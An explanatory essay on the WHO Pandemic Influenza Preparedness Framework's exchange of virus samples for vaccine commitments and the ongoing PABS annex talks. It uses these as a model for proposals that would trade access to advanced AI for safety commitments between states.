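# The WHO Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework as a model for sharing the benefits of AI

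## How the influenza framework exchanges virus samples for vaccines

The Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework (PIP Framework) is an international agreement on sharing influenza viruses and the vaccines and medicines that companies develop with them. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, adopted it on 24 May 2011. Countries send samples of new and threatening influenza viruses to a network of laboratories, and companies that want those samples commit to give WHO vaccines, medicines, licences or other help. Lawyers call this access and benefit-sharing, because those who obtain biological material share what they gain from it with those who provide it. Some people who write about AI propose a similar trade, in which states would get access to advanced AI and accept commitments on safety in return. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an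 IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on institutions for governing advanced AI, treats a related biodiversity treaty as such a "deal". The influenza agreement has the advantage of having operated for fifteen years. Huvos (2026), in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, calls it the first worldwide arrangement of this kind in public health and still the "only functioning" one, though she is not a neutral judge because she heads its secretariat.

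### Indonesia's refusal

An influenza vaccine has to match the circulating virus, which keeps changing. A manufacturer preparing for a pandemic therefore needs recent samples from wherever people are falling ill, which may well be a country with no vaccine industry. As Geng and Yu recount in *Navigating the policy landscape* (2026), a WHO network of laboratories has exchanged these samples since 1952, mostly through open sharing that no treaty required.

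In the mid-2000s H5N1, a bird influenza virus that sometimes infects people, hit Indonesia hard, and the government sent samples to the network. An Australian company then developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. The company offered it to Indonesia at US$20 a dose, according to *Access and Benefit Sharing* (2017), a critical account by the health activist network People's Health Movement. One dose for each of the country's more than 200 million people would have cost over $4 billion. According to the National Academies report *Countering the Pandemic Threat Through Global Coordination on Vaccines* (2022), when Indonesia needed vaccine, WHO told it that there was no process for supplying countries directly. WHO also acknowledged that others had applied for patents on modified versions of shared viruses without the consent of the countries that sent them. In December 2006 Indonesia announced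 that it would send no more H5N1 samples.

The refusal alarmed health officials because, without Indonesian strains, the network could not properly track the virus or keep diagnostic tests up to date. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) describes the attempts to end the refusal. Indonesia and WHO issued a joint statement in February 2007, and the next month the United States and Japan agreed to give six developing countries, including Indonesia, $18 million towards vaccine factories and a stockpile. Neither step ended the deadlock. Indonesia resumed some sharing that September, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, but the underlying dispute remained.

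Indonesia based its case on sovereignty. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty, national governments decide who may take genetic resources from their territory, and users need the country's prior informed consent and terms that both sides accept. Developing countries had wanted these rules to stop foreign companies from profiting from their biodiversity and giving them nothing in return. Indonesia applied the rules to a virus, which *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* identifies as the first explicit use of the convention in a dispute over human pathogens. The claim is now called "viral sovereignty".

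Fidler thought the extension was a poor fit. He argued that the convention protects resources that communities have cultivated and want to conserve, whereas H5N1 had come from outside Indonesia, had not been cultivated by anyone there, and was something every government hoped to eradicate. Influenza samples are also useful mainly because countries share them widely, so a rule that lets each state withhold its own undermines the purpose of collecting them. This is a good argument about the treaty's purpose but a weaker one about its wording, since the convention's definition of genetic material covers material of "plant, animal, microbial or other origin". Governments have since moved toward Indonesia's position. Geng and Yu reviewed the laws of all 193 UN member states and confirmed that 93 have binding rules on pathogen-related genetic resources.

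Indonesia's critics also cited the International Health Regulations, WHO's binding rules on outbreaks, which oblige states to report "public health information". The US delegation argued in 2007 that this duty covered virus samples and allowed no preconditions. But the Regulations do not expressly mention samples, and the revised version took effect only in June 2007, half a year after Indonesia had stopped sharing them. Whichever side was right about the law, Indonesia had used its sovereignty to withhold samples that other countries needed. The National Academies describe sovereignty as one of the few levers that countries of the Global South have for obtaining vaccines.

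In May 2007 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, passed a resolution that tied virus sharing to fair access to vaccines. Four years of often tense negotiation followed. The H1N1 pandemic of 2009 broke out during the negotiations and, as *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* recounts, revived the dispute over who gets vaccine. Member states eventually agreed on WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2011), in which they acknowledged each country's sovereignty over its own biological resources but also the need to act together against health risks. They also committed to sharing viruses and benefits "on an equal footing".

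The Nagoya Protocol of 2010, a broader treaty that supplements the biodiversity convention, has been in force since October 2014. Where a country's law requires it, a user must obtain that country's consent and negotiate with it over the benefits. For influenza, this could mean a separate negotiation with each source country while an outbreak spreads. *Pandemic Influenza Vaccines* shows how quickly samples moved in 2009, when the laboratories that prepare vaccine strains had the pandemic virus within days of its arrival at WHO's centres. The PIP Framework avoids case-by-case bargaining by fixing standard terms in advance. Whether it replaces national rules on consent and benefit-sharing still varies from country to country, as Geng and Yu explain. Several governments recognise it as a specialised instrument that takes the Protocol's place for these viruses, but the Protocol's parties have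 no common procedure for deciding whether it does.

### From a patient to a vaccine factory

The Framework covers only influenza viruses "with human pandemic potential", such as H5N1. It defines these as viruses that occur in nature, have infected people, and carry a haemagglutinin (a surface protein that the immune system recognises) so different from those of seasonal strains that they could spread as a pandemic. It does not cover seasonal influenza or other pathogens. The Framework also limits the exchange to physical material: patient specimens, virus isolates, genetic material from them, and the modified viruses that the network's laboratories prepare for vaccine production. This excludes genetic sequence data, the written record of a virus's genetic code.

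If a poultry worker catches H5N1, the specimen goes to a National Influenza Centre, a laboratory that the government designates and WHO recognises. The centre belongs to WHO's Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS). In 2017 GISRS had 143 such centres, 13 reference laboratories for H5 viruses, four regulatory laboratories and six WHO Collaborating Centres, which have global duties and more advanced equipment. The national centre should send the sample promptly, "as feasible", to a Collaborating Centre or reference laboratory of its country's choice. By sending it, the country consents to later transfers on the standard terms. The country can still give the same virus directly to anyone else, provided that WHO's laboratories have priority.

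Standard Material Transfer Agreement 1 (SMTA1) governs transfers between two GISRS laboratories. Neither has to sign it, because laboratories accept SMTA1 when they accept WHO's terms of reference for GISRS members. The receiving laboratory must record onward shipments in a public online tracking system. It must also try to involve scientists from the originating laboratory in its research and credit them in publications. SMTA1 has soft wording on patents, a grievance that had helped start the dispute. It states that neither laboratory "should seek" intellectual property rights over the material.

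The Collaborating Centre analyses the virus, reports to the country of origin and, if the strain looks threatening, may turn it into a candidate vaccine virus. Scientists often use a hybrid of two or more influenza viruses because it grows better in eggs or cell cultures. The hybrid still counts as material under the Framework, so a company cannot avoid the Framework's terms by requesting the hybrid instead of the original virus.

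When a vaccine maker requests the candidate virus, it signs Standard Material Transfer Agreement 2 (SMTA2) with WHO, because the material is about to leave GISRS. The shipment includes a notice that the company must sign the agreement. Except in exceptional cases, the company may pass the virus on only to others that have such a contract with WHO. In 2019 the Assembly clarified that some firms that use the material indirectly must also sign, and WHO included this change in the second edition of the text. The country where the poultry worker fell ill is not a party to SMTA2, so it has no contractual claim to doses in return for its sample. WHO collects the benefits and distributes them by public health risk and need, giving priority to developing countries, particularly those where the virus has appeared.

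The Framework does not legally bind governments to share virus samples, because the Assembly adopted it under Article 23 of WHO's constitution, which empowers the Assembly to make recommendations. The two agreements, SMTA1 and SMTA2, are binding. *A roadmap to equity in pandemic preparedness, prevention and response* explains that they operate under private law, like commercial contracts. Laboratories can take a dispute under SMTA1 to WHO's Director-General, who may recommend a solution and, after a serious breach, can revoke a laboratory's WHO designation. Disputes under SMTA2 that the parties cannot settle go to binding arbitration. Rourke (2019), in *Access by Design, Benefits if Convenient*, acknowledges that other writers have praised this use of enforceable contracts under a nonbinding resolution, although her title suggests she has doubts about the delivery of benefits.

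### What a manufacturer owes

A company that makes vaccines or antiviral medicines must choose at least two of six commitments:

- donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine production to WHO, in real time;
- reserve at least 10% of that production for WHO at affordable prices, also in real time;
- donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral medicine;
- reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices;
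- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair and reasonable terms, with affordable royalties;
- license it to them free of royalties, or give WHO a free licence that WHO can pass on.

"Real time" means that WHO gets its share as the factory produces it during the pandemic, not after the company has served its other customers. Because manufacturers differ, a footnote to the 10% figures allows WHO to negotiate anywhere between 5% and 20%. Makers of other products, such as diagnostic kits, need to choose only one commitment from a separate list. Universities and research institutes must also sign an SMTA2, but they only have to consider contributing. According to WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* page, 29 of 76 such institutions had offered something anyway, mostly training for laboratories.

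For example, a firm that makes 400 million doses in a pandemic may have agreed to donate 10% to WHO and offer it another 10% at affordable prices. WHO then receives 40 million doses free and can get another 40 million at an affordable price, though someone has to pay for those. The firm can sell the other 320 million as it likes. Governments have agreed to urge manufacturers to charge poorer countries less for those doses, but SMTA2 does not require this of a firm that has chosen these two options.

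The menu leaves room for quite different outcomes from the same factory:

| Commitments chosen | Donated (million doses) | Reserved at affordable prices (million doses) | Left to sell freely (million doses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% donated, 10% reserved | 40 | 40 | 320 |
| 7.5% donated, 7.5% reserved | 30 | 30 | 340 |
| 8% donated, 2% reserved | 32 | 8 | 360 |
| 5% donated, 5% reserved | 20 | 20 | 360 |
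| 10% donated, plus a licence | 40 | 0 | 360 |
| Both licensing options | 0 | 0 | 400 |

The official menu does not rule out the last row, in which WHO receives no doses and manufacturers in developing countries receive the right to make their own. But none of the nine contracts that WHO had signed with vaccine and antiviral makers by March 2017 included a licence, according to a list from the People's Health Movement. In five of the nine, the company promised to donate 8% of production and reserve 2%. Sanofi promised the largest total, with 7.5% donated and 7.5% reserved. Eight of the nine contracts reserved less than 5% of production, which is below the range in the footnote. The typical contract was therefore mostly a donation, and its total was about half of the 20% in the worked example.

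WHO has signed more contracts since. AMSA International's *Six years after COVID-19's global alarm* (2026) counts 19 with makers of pandemic products, eight of them from 2025, and reports that they secure more than 900 million vaccine doses. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* puts these doses, none of which has been made yet, at about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production.

### The annual payment

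Companies have to provide most of what they promise under SMTA2 only when a pandemic occurs, but the Partnership Contribution raises money every year. Manufacturers of influenza vaccines, diagnostics and medicines pay it if they use GISRS, in addition to anything they owe under an SMTA2. Member states set the total at half the running costs of GISRS, which were about $56.5 million in 2010, making the contribution a little over $28 million. The 2011 text provides for the sum to change as the costs change, yet WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution* page still gives it as $28 million a year.

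WHO sends out a questionnaire each year to identify which companies should pay. Industry representatives agreed among themselves on a formula that divides the total based on each company's nature and capacity. According to the People's Health Movement, 47 contributors paid $117.8 million from 2012 to January 2017, and four of them (GlaxoSmithKline, Roche, Sanofi Pasteur and Novartis) paid about 80% of it. The smallest contributor, the Lanzhou Institute of Biological Products in China, paid $2,173.

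The Director-General decides how to spend the money, with advice from a group of 18 independent experts drawn from all six WHO regions. Under the first plan, for 2013 to 2016, 70% went to preparedness and WHO held back 30% for use in a pandemic. Preparedness covered laboratories and surveillance, the agencies that approve vaccines, studies of how much disease influenza causes, public communication, and plans for getting vaccine to people. According to WHO's *Influenza* (2024), a set of questions and answers on the Framework, most of the money still goes to preparedness, for projects in countries with weak capacity, and a smaller part goes into the pandemic reserve. Part of the companies' money also pays for running the Framework, including the staff who negotiate SMTA2s with them.

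By 2026 WHO had collected $350 million and supported projects in 86 countries. The head of Egypt's drug authority credits the programme with helping the agency become the first regulator in Africa to reach WHO's third maturity level for both vaccines and medicines, though WHO chose this testimonial for an anniversary page. Huvos describes the money as limited and as a supplement to other funding.

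## Why access has proved firmer than benefits

Companies have made the annual payments, but they have so far only promised most of the products they owe. WHO counts more than 100 signed SMTA2s. By December 2025 these contracts had secured commitments for up to 5 million courses of antiviral medicine and 250,000 diagnostic kits, as well as about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production. Only 19 of the contracts are with makers of pandemic products, so the number signed overstates what WHO can expect to receive.

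How many people 11% would protect depends on how much vaccine the world can make. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* (2025), an article with an author at the vaccine maker Sanofi, cites WHO estimates of 4.13 billion doses in a moderate scenario and 8.26 billion in the best case. Eleven per cent would give WHO about 454 million doses in the moderate scenario and 909 million in the best case, so AMSA International's figure of more than 900 million is probably based on the best case. According to the article, most H5N1 vaccines are likely to require two doses per person, so WHO's share would cover between 227 million and 454 million people, in a world of more than 8 billion. The article also acknowledges that poorer countries will probably need more than manufacturers have committed.

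In 2016, an expert review called the Framework an "essential instrument" for pandemic preparedness. The reviewers thought it had made the world's capacity to respond more predictable, according to *Discussing the Drawbacks of the Implementation of Access and Benefit Sharing*, which itself argues that the Framework leaves much unresolved. They could assess laboratories, contracts and payments, but not deliveries of pandemic vaccine. There have still been none, because the last influenza pandemic was in 2009, two years before the Framework was adopted. *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* describes the promised doses as a "virtual vaccine stockpile", which factories would begin to fill only once a pandemic had started.

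COVID-19 gives some reason to doubt that manufacturers would supply WHO on time. Wealthy governments sign advance purchase agreements, which reserve doses and factory capacity before a pandemic begins, and *Balancing Innovation and Equity* states that manufacturers must honour these first. That is hard to reconcile with the promise in SMTA2, their contract with WHO, to supply it in real time. Governments can also block exports. During COVID-19, 104 countries banned or limited exports of vaccines and critical raw materials. By the end of 2021, 75% of people in wealthy countries had received two doses, while in some of the poorest countries fewer than 2% had received one. Africa has no factories that make influenza vaccine in bulk, so its doses would have to come from abroad. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* suggests negotiating export waivers, but a manufacturer cannot grant one in its contract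 with WHO.

### Who can enforce the promise

Rourke's 2019 article finds a weakness in the contracts. A country gives its consent when it sends the sample, but SMTA2 binds only the company and WHO, so the country and the company have no binding agreement with each other. *A roadmap to equity in pandemic preparedness, prevention and response* draws on her work to make the same point. Access is therefore secure even though the benefits may not be delivered.

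The order of events makes this worse, because the company receives the virus first and owes most of its doses later, perhaps by many years, when nobody can usefully take the virus back. WHO would have to pursue a defaulting company in the middle of an emergency while depending on the same company for vaccine. Arbitration could produce an award, but probably too late for the people who needed the doses. The negotiators expected that WHO, as go-between, would get developing countries a fairer deal than they could get alone. *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* reports doubts that WHO has the bargaining power the negotiators anticipated.

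There is a good reason for the missing contract, though. Separate agreements between every source country and every manufacturer would bring back the case-by-case bargaining the Framework was meant to prevent, and countries without the virus might get nothing. Access is also less secure than Rourke's conclusion suggests. A country that lost confidence in the benefits could still stop sending samples, as Indonesia did, although that threat gives it leverage only over samples it has not yet sent.

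A company may be able to avoid the contract because, as Geng and Yu note, genetic sequence data are not shared under the same agreements as samples. A laboratory that has the sequence can order synthetic copies of the virus's genes, or design an mRNA vaccine, which gives the body's cells instructions for making a viral protein, without requesting a sample and so without having to sign. The gap is limited for now, since much influenza vaccine production still relies on eggs and therefore needs a virus that grows well in them. It will widen if manufacturers move to mRNA, which *Balancing Innovation and Equity* lists among the innovations likely to matter soonest because it is fast.

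Other legal scholars object to trading samples for benefits at all. They argue that equity cannot be a transaction, because people need vaccine when they are at risk, whether or not their government has a useful virus to offer. They would give scientists everywhere access to pathogens and set separate rules for distributing vaccines and medicines, based on solidarity against a shared threat. This criticism applies only partly to the influenza system, because WHO distributes its doses by risk and need, and a country does not have to supply a virus to receive them. But the size of WHO's supply still depends on what companies are willing to give in return for samples.

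The Framework's defenders point to what it does between pandemics. Farida Al Hosani, who heads the Global Institute for Disease Elimination, praises it on WHO's anniversary page because it "doesn't wait for the pandemic to unlock its resources". In 2025, according to WHO's *PIP Update July-December 2025* (2026), the companies' money helped Bhutan train more than 140 health professionals and others, and run pandemic simulations at five hospitals. North Korea held a nationwide exercise to update its 2019 influenza plan. Huvos goes further and presents the Framework as a model for future approaches to global health security.

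These benefits are real but modest, and a count of vaccine doses alone would leave them out. The $350 million collected since the Framework began comes to no more than about $4 million for each of the 86 countries supported, and less after subtracting the pandemic reserve and running costs. Hugo López-Gatell, Mexico's health representative in Geneva, calls the Framework a "pristine example" of putting access and benefits on an equal footing. It is too early to say that about the vaccine, which was what Indonesia had wanted.

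### The talks on a wider system

The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Article 12 provides for a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing system (PABS), which would extend the influenza exchange to other pathogens with pandemic potential and would cover sequence data as well as samples. According to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), a report for the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, the article requires rapid sharing of samples and data and, again "on an equal footing", rapid and fair sharing of the benefits.

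For a pandemic, the agreement sets a target of 20% of real-time production (Independent Panel, 2025), nearly twice the share of vaccine that WHO has secured for influenza. The promise is weaker for a public health emergency of international concern, which WHO can declare well before a pandemic. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing for the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, points out that paragraph 7 of the article requires only "options" for access to products and sets no percentage. In both cases, the duties would come from contracts between WHO and "participating manufacturers", so much depends on which companies participate and why.

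Governments left these questions to an annex, and the agreement cannot take effect without it. A working group began negotiating in July 2025. On 22 May 2026 the Assembly gave it another year, until May 2027. The Assembly also told the group to develop legally binding contracts. Buder observes that this leaves less room for voluntary benefits or benefits that companies would negotiate later.

In July 2026 the negotiators received two designs, one from the Africa Group and one from the European Union. Both include a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO, databases that WHO recognises, and binding contracts. Both would give each sample a permanent identifier that stays attached to any sequence made from it. They differ on who holds the data and when a user must commit to sharing benefits.

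Under the Africa Group's federated model, each country keeps its sequence data in a database of its choice. A researcher registers once with a central hub, accepts the terms, and analyses the data inside a secure online environment. The raw sequences stay where they are unless the country permits a download. In *Pandemic Talks*, Cullinan (2026) reports that a manufacturer would have to accept a data agreement with the country or a regional body and sign a contract with WHO to set aside 10% of its products for donation and 10% for sale at cost. This would close the gap Rourke identified, because the supplier of the data would have its own agreement with the user.

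The EU and others object that a centralised system could slow access. The Africa Group replies that a European genomic data project already works in a similar way across 22 countries and answers queries in about 5 to 30 minutes. That delay seems tolerable for a single query, but it is less clear how the system would cope with a new outbreak, when laboratories worldwide want to work on the same sequence at once.

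The EU's hybrid model starts from the fact that scientists already share sequences in several places. GenBank, for example, lets anyone use its data without registering, while GISAID requires users to identify themselves. The EU would keep both kinds of database and offer countries three routes for sharing, which Shashikant and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Working group considers conceptual design of PABS system*, describe as traffic lights:

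- on the green route, a recipient of samples signs a shipping agreement but makes no commitment to share benefits;
- on the orange route, the recipient promises to sign a benefit-sharing contract later;
- on the red route, the recipient must sign that contract before getting access.

Sequence data would have the same three routes, and some databases on the green route could admit anonymous users. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan, writing for Third World Network, an advocacy group that sides with the developing countries, say that the EU prefers the green route. They also point out that the orange route has no deadline for signing and no penalty for failing to sign. These gaps are serious because a company that already has the virus has little reason to hurry. *Legal experts reject WHO-proposed pathogen sharing model* (Muhoozi, 2026) reports a similar complaint about a hybrid design. The experts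 argue that it separates access from the duty to share benefits, and that anonymous users would be difficult to trace.

The case for the hybrid model is that strict conditions may drive users away. The EU and other industrialised countries warned that full contractual duties from the earliest stage of research could slow the work, burden small companies and encourage people to bypass the system. Alexandra Finch of the Panel for a Global Public Health Convention said a hybrid best reflects how scientists share data and could bring in "a wider pool of benefits", Cullinan reports. But Finch also wants enforceable duties, which the green route as described does not include, and identifiers that show how people use the data.

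### What each side wants

Developing countries mostly want contracts before access. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that more than 80 of them submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025, and that when talks resumed in September 2026, nearly every regional bloc that spoke at the opening asked for binding terms. The Caribbean states distrust voluntary measures. They said that during COVID-19, pathogens and sequences were shared in good time, but small islands were still at the back of the queue for vaccines because they had less money to spend.

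The dispute extends to international emergencies short of a pandemic. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that some developed countries wanted access to pathogens that might cause such an emergency but would not commit to sharing products during one. Many countries, especially developed ones, also want governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen. One delegate from a developing country replied that countries like theirs could not accept any duty to share without contracts and benefits at the early stages.

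Manufacturers have made their own pledge, the Berlin Declaration, which is described on IFPMA's *Pandemic preparedness* page. In it, the international pharmaceutical federation (IFPMA) and two other industry bodies, one representing manufacturers in developing countries, undertake to reserve part of their real-time production for priority populations in lower-income countries. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* calls for steadier demand for seasonal vaccine, since seasonal sales largely determine how much pandemic vaccine the factories can make. It also calls for more advance purchase agreements and a place for industry in decisions about preparedness. Stronger seasonal demand would help everyone by increasing the total supply, but if only rich countries buy in advance, other countries could wait longer for vaccine.

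The working group met again from 2 to 13 November 2026. At the opening, Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group, warned that nobody would trust a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience", which is nearly Rourke's title. Indonesia, now speaking for a cross-regional group of countries, said that no country wanted to depend on charity in the next pandemic. Both remarks appear in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026).

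The session ended without an agreement. Its Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026), and the negotiators plan further rounds in January, February and March. Governments again committed to finishing by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

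### Enforcing benefits at the point of sale

Love thinks that both models rely on the wrong kind of leverage. A company that can get a virus elsewhere has little reason to commit part of its production in exchange for a sample from PABS. COVID-19 spread so widely that samples were easy to find. Love also notes that many countries have already signed agreements to share pathogens outside PABS. Those agreements give the recipients a source of samples without the commitments that the annex would impose.

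Pakistan rejected this argument at the November session. According to Cullinan, its delegate said that "availability somewhere" is different from access that is timely, lawful and traceable. That distinction may hold for a company that wants legal certainty or needs a new virus in the first days of an outbreak, but it is less convincing once the virus has spread to several continents.

Love has two further objections to conditions on access. Researchers learn more when they can combine sequences with clinical records, protein structures and other data, and rules that track each sequence make this harder. Companies also increasingly design vaccines and drugs with AI models trained on millions of viral sequences. Such a model does not keep each sequence as a separate record. It may therefore be impossible to prove that one country's data led to a particular product, which would make a duty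 that depends on such proof easy to escape.

Knowledge Ecology International would therefore make benefit sharing a condition of sale. Each country in the agreement would require any manufacturer that wants to register or sell a pandemic product there to show a binding contract with WHO. The rule would apply only to products for the pathogen in question, whether or not the company had used PABS samples or data. In a pandemic, the contract would have to provide the shares set out in Article 12. In a lesser emergency, it would give WHO options to obtain products as donations or at affordable prices. Finding another source of virus would not exempt a company from the rule, and a large national market is hard to replace.

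This rule would give stronger leverage than a sample does, and it would also close the sequence data gap. But it would shift enforcement to governments with large markets, and Love acknowledges that some do not want the job or doubt that others would do it. Governments could also ignore the rule and cite national security, as some did during COVID-19. The hardest case would be a company with a good vaccine and no WHO contract. A health ministry would have to withhold the vaccine from its own population during a pandemic to secure doses for people elsewhere, and few would do that. The rule would work best if companies had to sign well before an outbreak, when refusing them would do less harm.

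## What AI governance writers propose to exchange

In the influenza system, a country sends in a virus sample and hopes for vaccine in return. Most AI proposals would instead ask a country to regulate powerful AI, or help stop its spread, in exchange for using AI that other countries have built. Providing such access is generally called AI benefit sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines this as efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to AI's economic and wider social benefits. The definition includes gifts for which the donor asks nothing in return.

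### What countries could share, and why

Dennis and colleagues divide the options into development resources, access to AI systems, and money. Development resources are computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of how to train a model. Computing power suits donors because a recipient can use it for many purposes, and because a cloud provider can increase, reduce or withdraw it. But each resource is of little use without the others. A country with few engineers can't do much with chips, and about a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access.

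Model access means using an AI model through an app or hosted service, or downloading an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published. Cost is one barrier. In January 2025 ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere, which is at least a fifth of average income in a low-income country. Companies could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do, although customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price. Governments could also subsidise access. The US Export-Import Bank lends to foreign buyers of American AI, but from January 2020 to September 2023 it authorised only about $8 million for this.

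Money is the most flexible benefit because a government can spend it on AI or on something it needs more. It could come from taxes on AI profits or from donations by AI companies. Under the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal, AI companies would promise to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold, and would make that promise before they earned profits that large.

The reasons for sharing also differ. Some advocates want faster growth in poorer countries, while others want those countries to be able to build and regulate their own AI, which Dennis and colleagues call technological self-determination. Governments with leading AI companies may have geopolitical reasons, such as winning allies, customers or support for their preferred rules. These aims can conflict. A country that wants independence would probably prefer chips and trained engineers, but a government that wants influence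 has reason to offer a hosted service it can switch off. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen writes from the US government's perspective and separates benefit-sharing from power-sharing, though he calls the distinction "fuzzy". For instance, a large supply of computing power could raise a country's income and also help it compete with the country that supplied it.

### Why attach conditions

Conditional access is meant to address a collective action problem. All states may be safer if everyone follows common rules on dangerous AI, but each may do better by ignoring them, particularly if it fears that the rules will hold back its own industry. Dennis and colleagues suggest making access to AI's benefits depend on taking part in international safety efforts, so that a state that stays out would lose that access.

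The AI access offered to a country must be worth more to it than ignoring the rules. As an invented example, suppose a country would earn an extra $2 billion a year by letting its developers skip safety tests. The added risk costs that country $1 billion, and other countries bear the rest of the harm, so it gains $1 billion by ignoring the rules. If following them brings AI access worth $1.5 billion, it is $500 million better off complying. But the country must believe the offer. If it sees only an even chance of getting the access, the offer is worth $750 million to it, which is too little. The offer also fails if the country can get most of the same access without complying.

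Sharing might also reduce competition between states. A country that expects a share of the gains has less to fear from losing a race to build advanced AI, and may take fewer risks to win it. But the form of sharing matters. In some models of AI competition that Dennis and colleagues cite, sharing AI technology can increase competition, because a lagging country that receives it may decide that it now has a chance of winning and join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

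### Who offers, who commits and who enforces

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies, which together contribute more than 90% of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. Members would regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) within their borders and work together to keep dangerous systems from nonmembers. The states that gain most from AI would have to fund benefits for the others, especially in the Global South. Recipients could choose among subsidised model access, help in adapting models to local needs, computing capacity for running them, training and cash. In the influenza framework, vaccine makers choose which benefits to provide from a list of options, so O'Keefe's proposal gives recipients a stronger position, at least in principle.

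A central organisation would set the safety standards, and member governments would write them into national law. The organisation's experts would conduct inspections, members would review one another, and powerful states would use intelligence and diplomacy to find lapses. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software. This threat is serious for a country that imports its chips but much weaker for the United States, whose companies design them, so it would do little to make the United States deliver the benefits it had promised.

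Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The countries that control the chip supply chain would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that meet agreed safeguards. An importing state would have to regulate frontier AI and keep track of its chips. A new International AI Agency would develop the safeguards and check compliance, and exporting states would enforce the safeguards by refusing to sell to states that don't comply. The agency would also have a mandate to spread AI's benefits through training, computing infrastructure and joint projects.

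Belfield expects this to work because stockpiled chips go out of date within a few years, or even months, so a state that breaks the rules would soon fall behind. Exporters could also build controls into the hardware, for example by making chips slow down or stop working without a regularly renewed digital certificate. The scheme would not affect ordinary computing, since it covers less than 1% of high-end chips. Belfield accepts that importers such as Saudi Arabia might resent the arrangement, and that critics could call it an unfair division between states that are allowed a dangerous capability and states that are not. He replies that US export controls already deny China advanced chips, while his agreement would give it a way to regain access.

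*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". The framework combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with training and other capacity-building, and nonproliferation of dangerous capabilities. It also sets out what countries of the Global Majority, roughly the developing world, need in place before they can use AI.

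*Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), a companion set of recommendations from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative for the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026, sets out more clearly who would do what. Governments signing the summit declaration would commit to open-weight models, datasets that represent more cultures, and responsible licensing. India's national supercomputing programme could host the first shared hub, which would provide computing credits and train government teams from partner countries. The recommendations include no penalty for a government that signs and then does nothing. Open-weight models would also be a poor reward for compliance, because countries that ignore the safety rules can download them just as easily.

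Ho and colleagues outlined an earlier version in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). Their Frontier AI Collaborative would pool money from member states and development programmes, buy or build AI systems, and distribute them to people the market serves badly. It would work with leading companies to get the technology, and with local businesses and governments to learn what people needed. More speculatively, Ho and colleagues thought it could also reduce tension between competing states by giving them a legitimate route to powerful AI.

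Some treaty proposals would put the most dangerous AI development under joint control. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several of these. One of them, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues), would let only an international laboratory develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk. Above a higher level, nobody could develop them until adequate safety measures existed. Participating states would give up the right to build the riskiest models alone, which is a larger concession than following common safety standards.

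### The precedents they cite

AI governance writers most often cite nuclear agreements as precedents. Dennis and colleagues write that "grand bargains" have succeeded in other fields and give the example of Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 programme for promoting peaceful nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. They take the comparison from O'Keefe, so the two works are not independent support for it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses climate and trade treaties instead.

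| Source | Precedent | What it is meant to illustrate |
|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | Atoms for Peace, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Peaceful benefits combined with limits on dangerous uses |
| O'Keefe | The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering | Common standards that states enforce at home and review in one another |
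| O'Keefe | COCOM, the Cold War committee on export controls | Allies jointly restricting technology |
| Belfield | The IAEA and the NPT | An inspection agency backed by limits on exports |
| Belfield | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Inspections combined with benefit sharing |
| Dennis and colleagues | Atoms for Peace | Benefits in return for safety commitments |
| Dennis and colleagues | Gavi, which helps poorer countries buy vaccines | International subsidies for access |
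| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Patent pools and differentiated licences for medicines | Wider access to proprietary technology |
| *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* | The UN climate convention and the trade agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS | Shared but unequal duties, and technology transfer |

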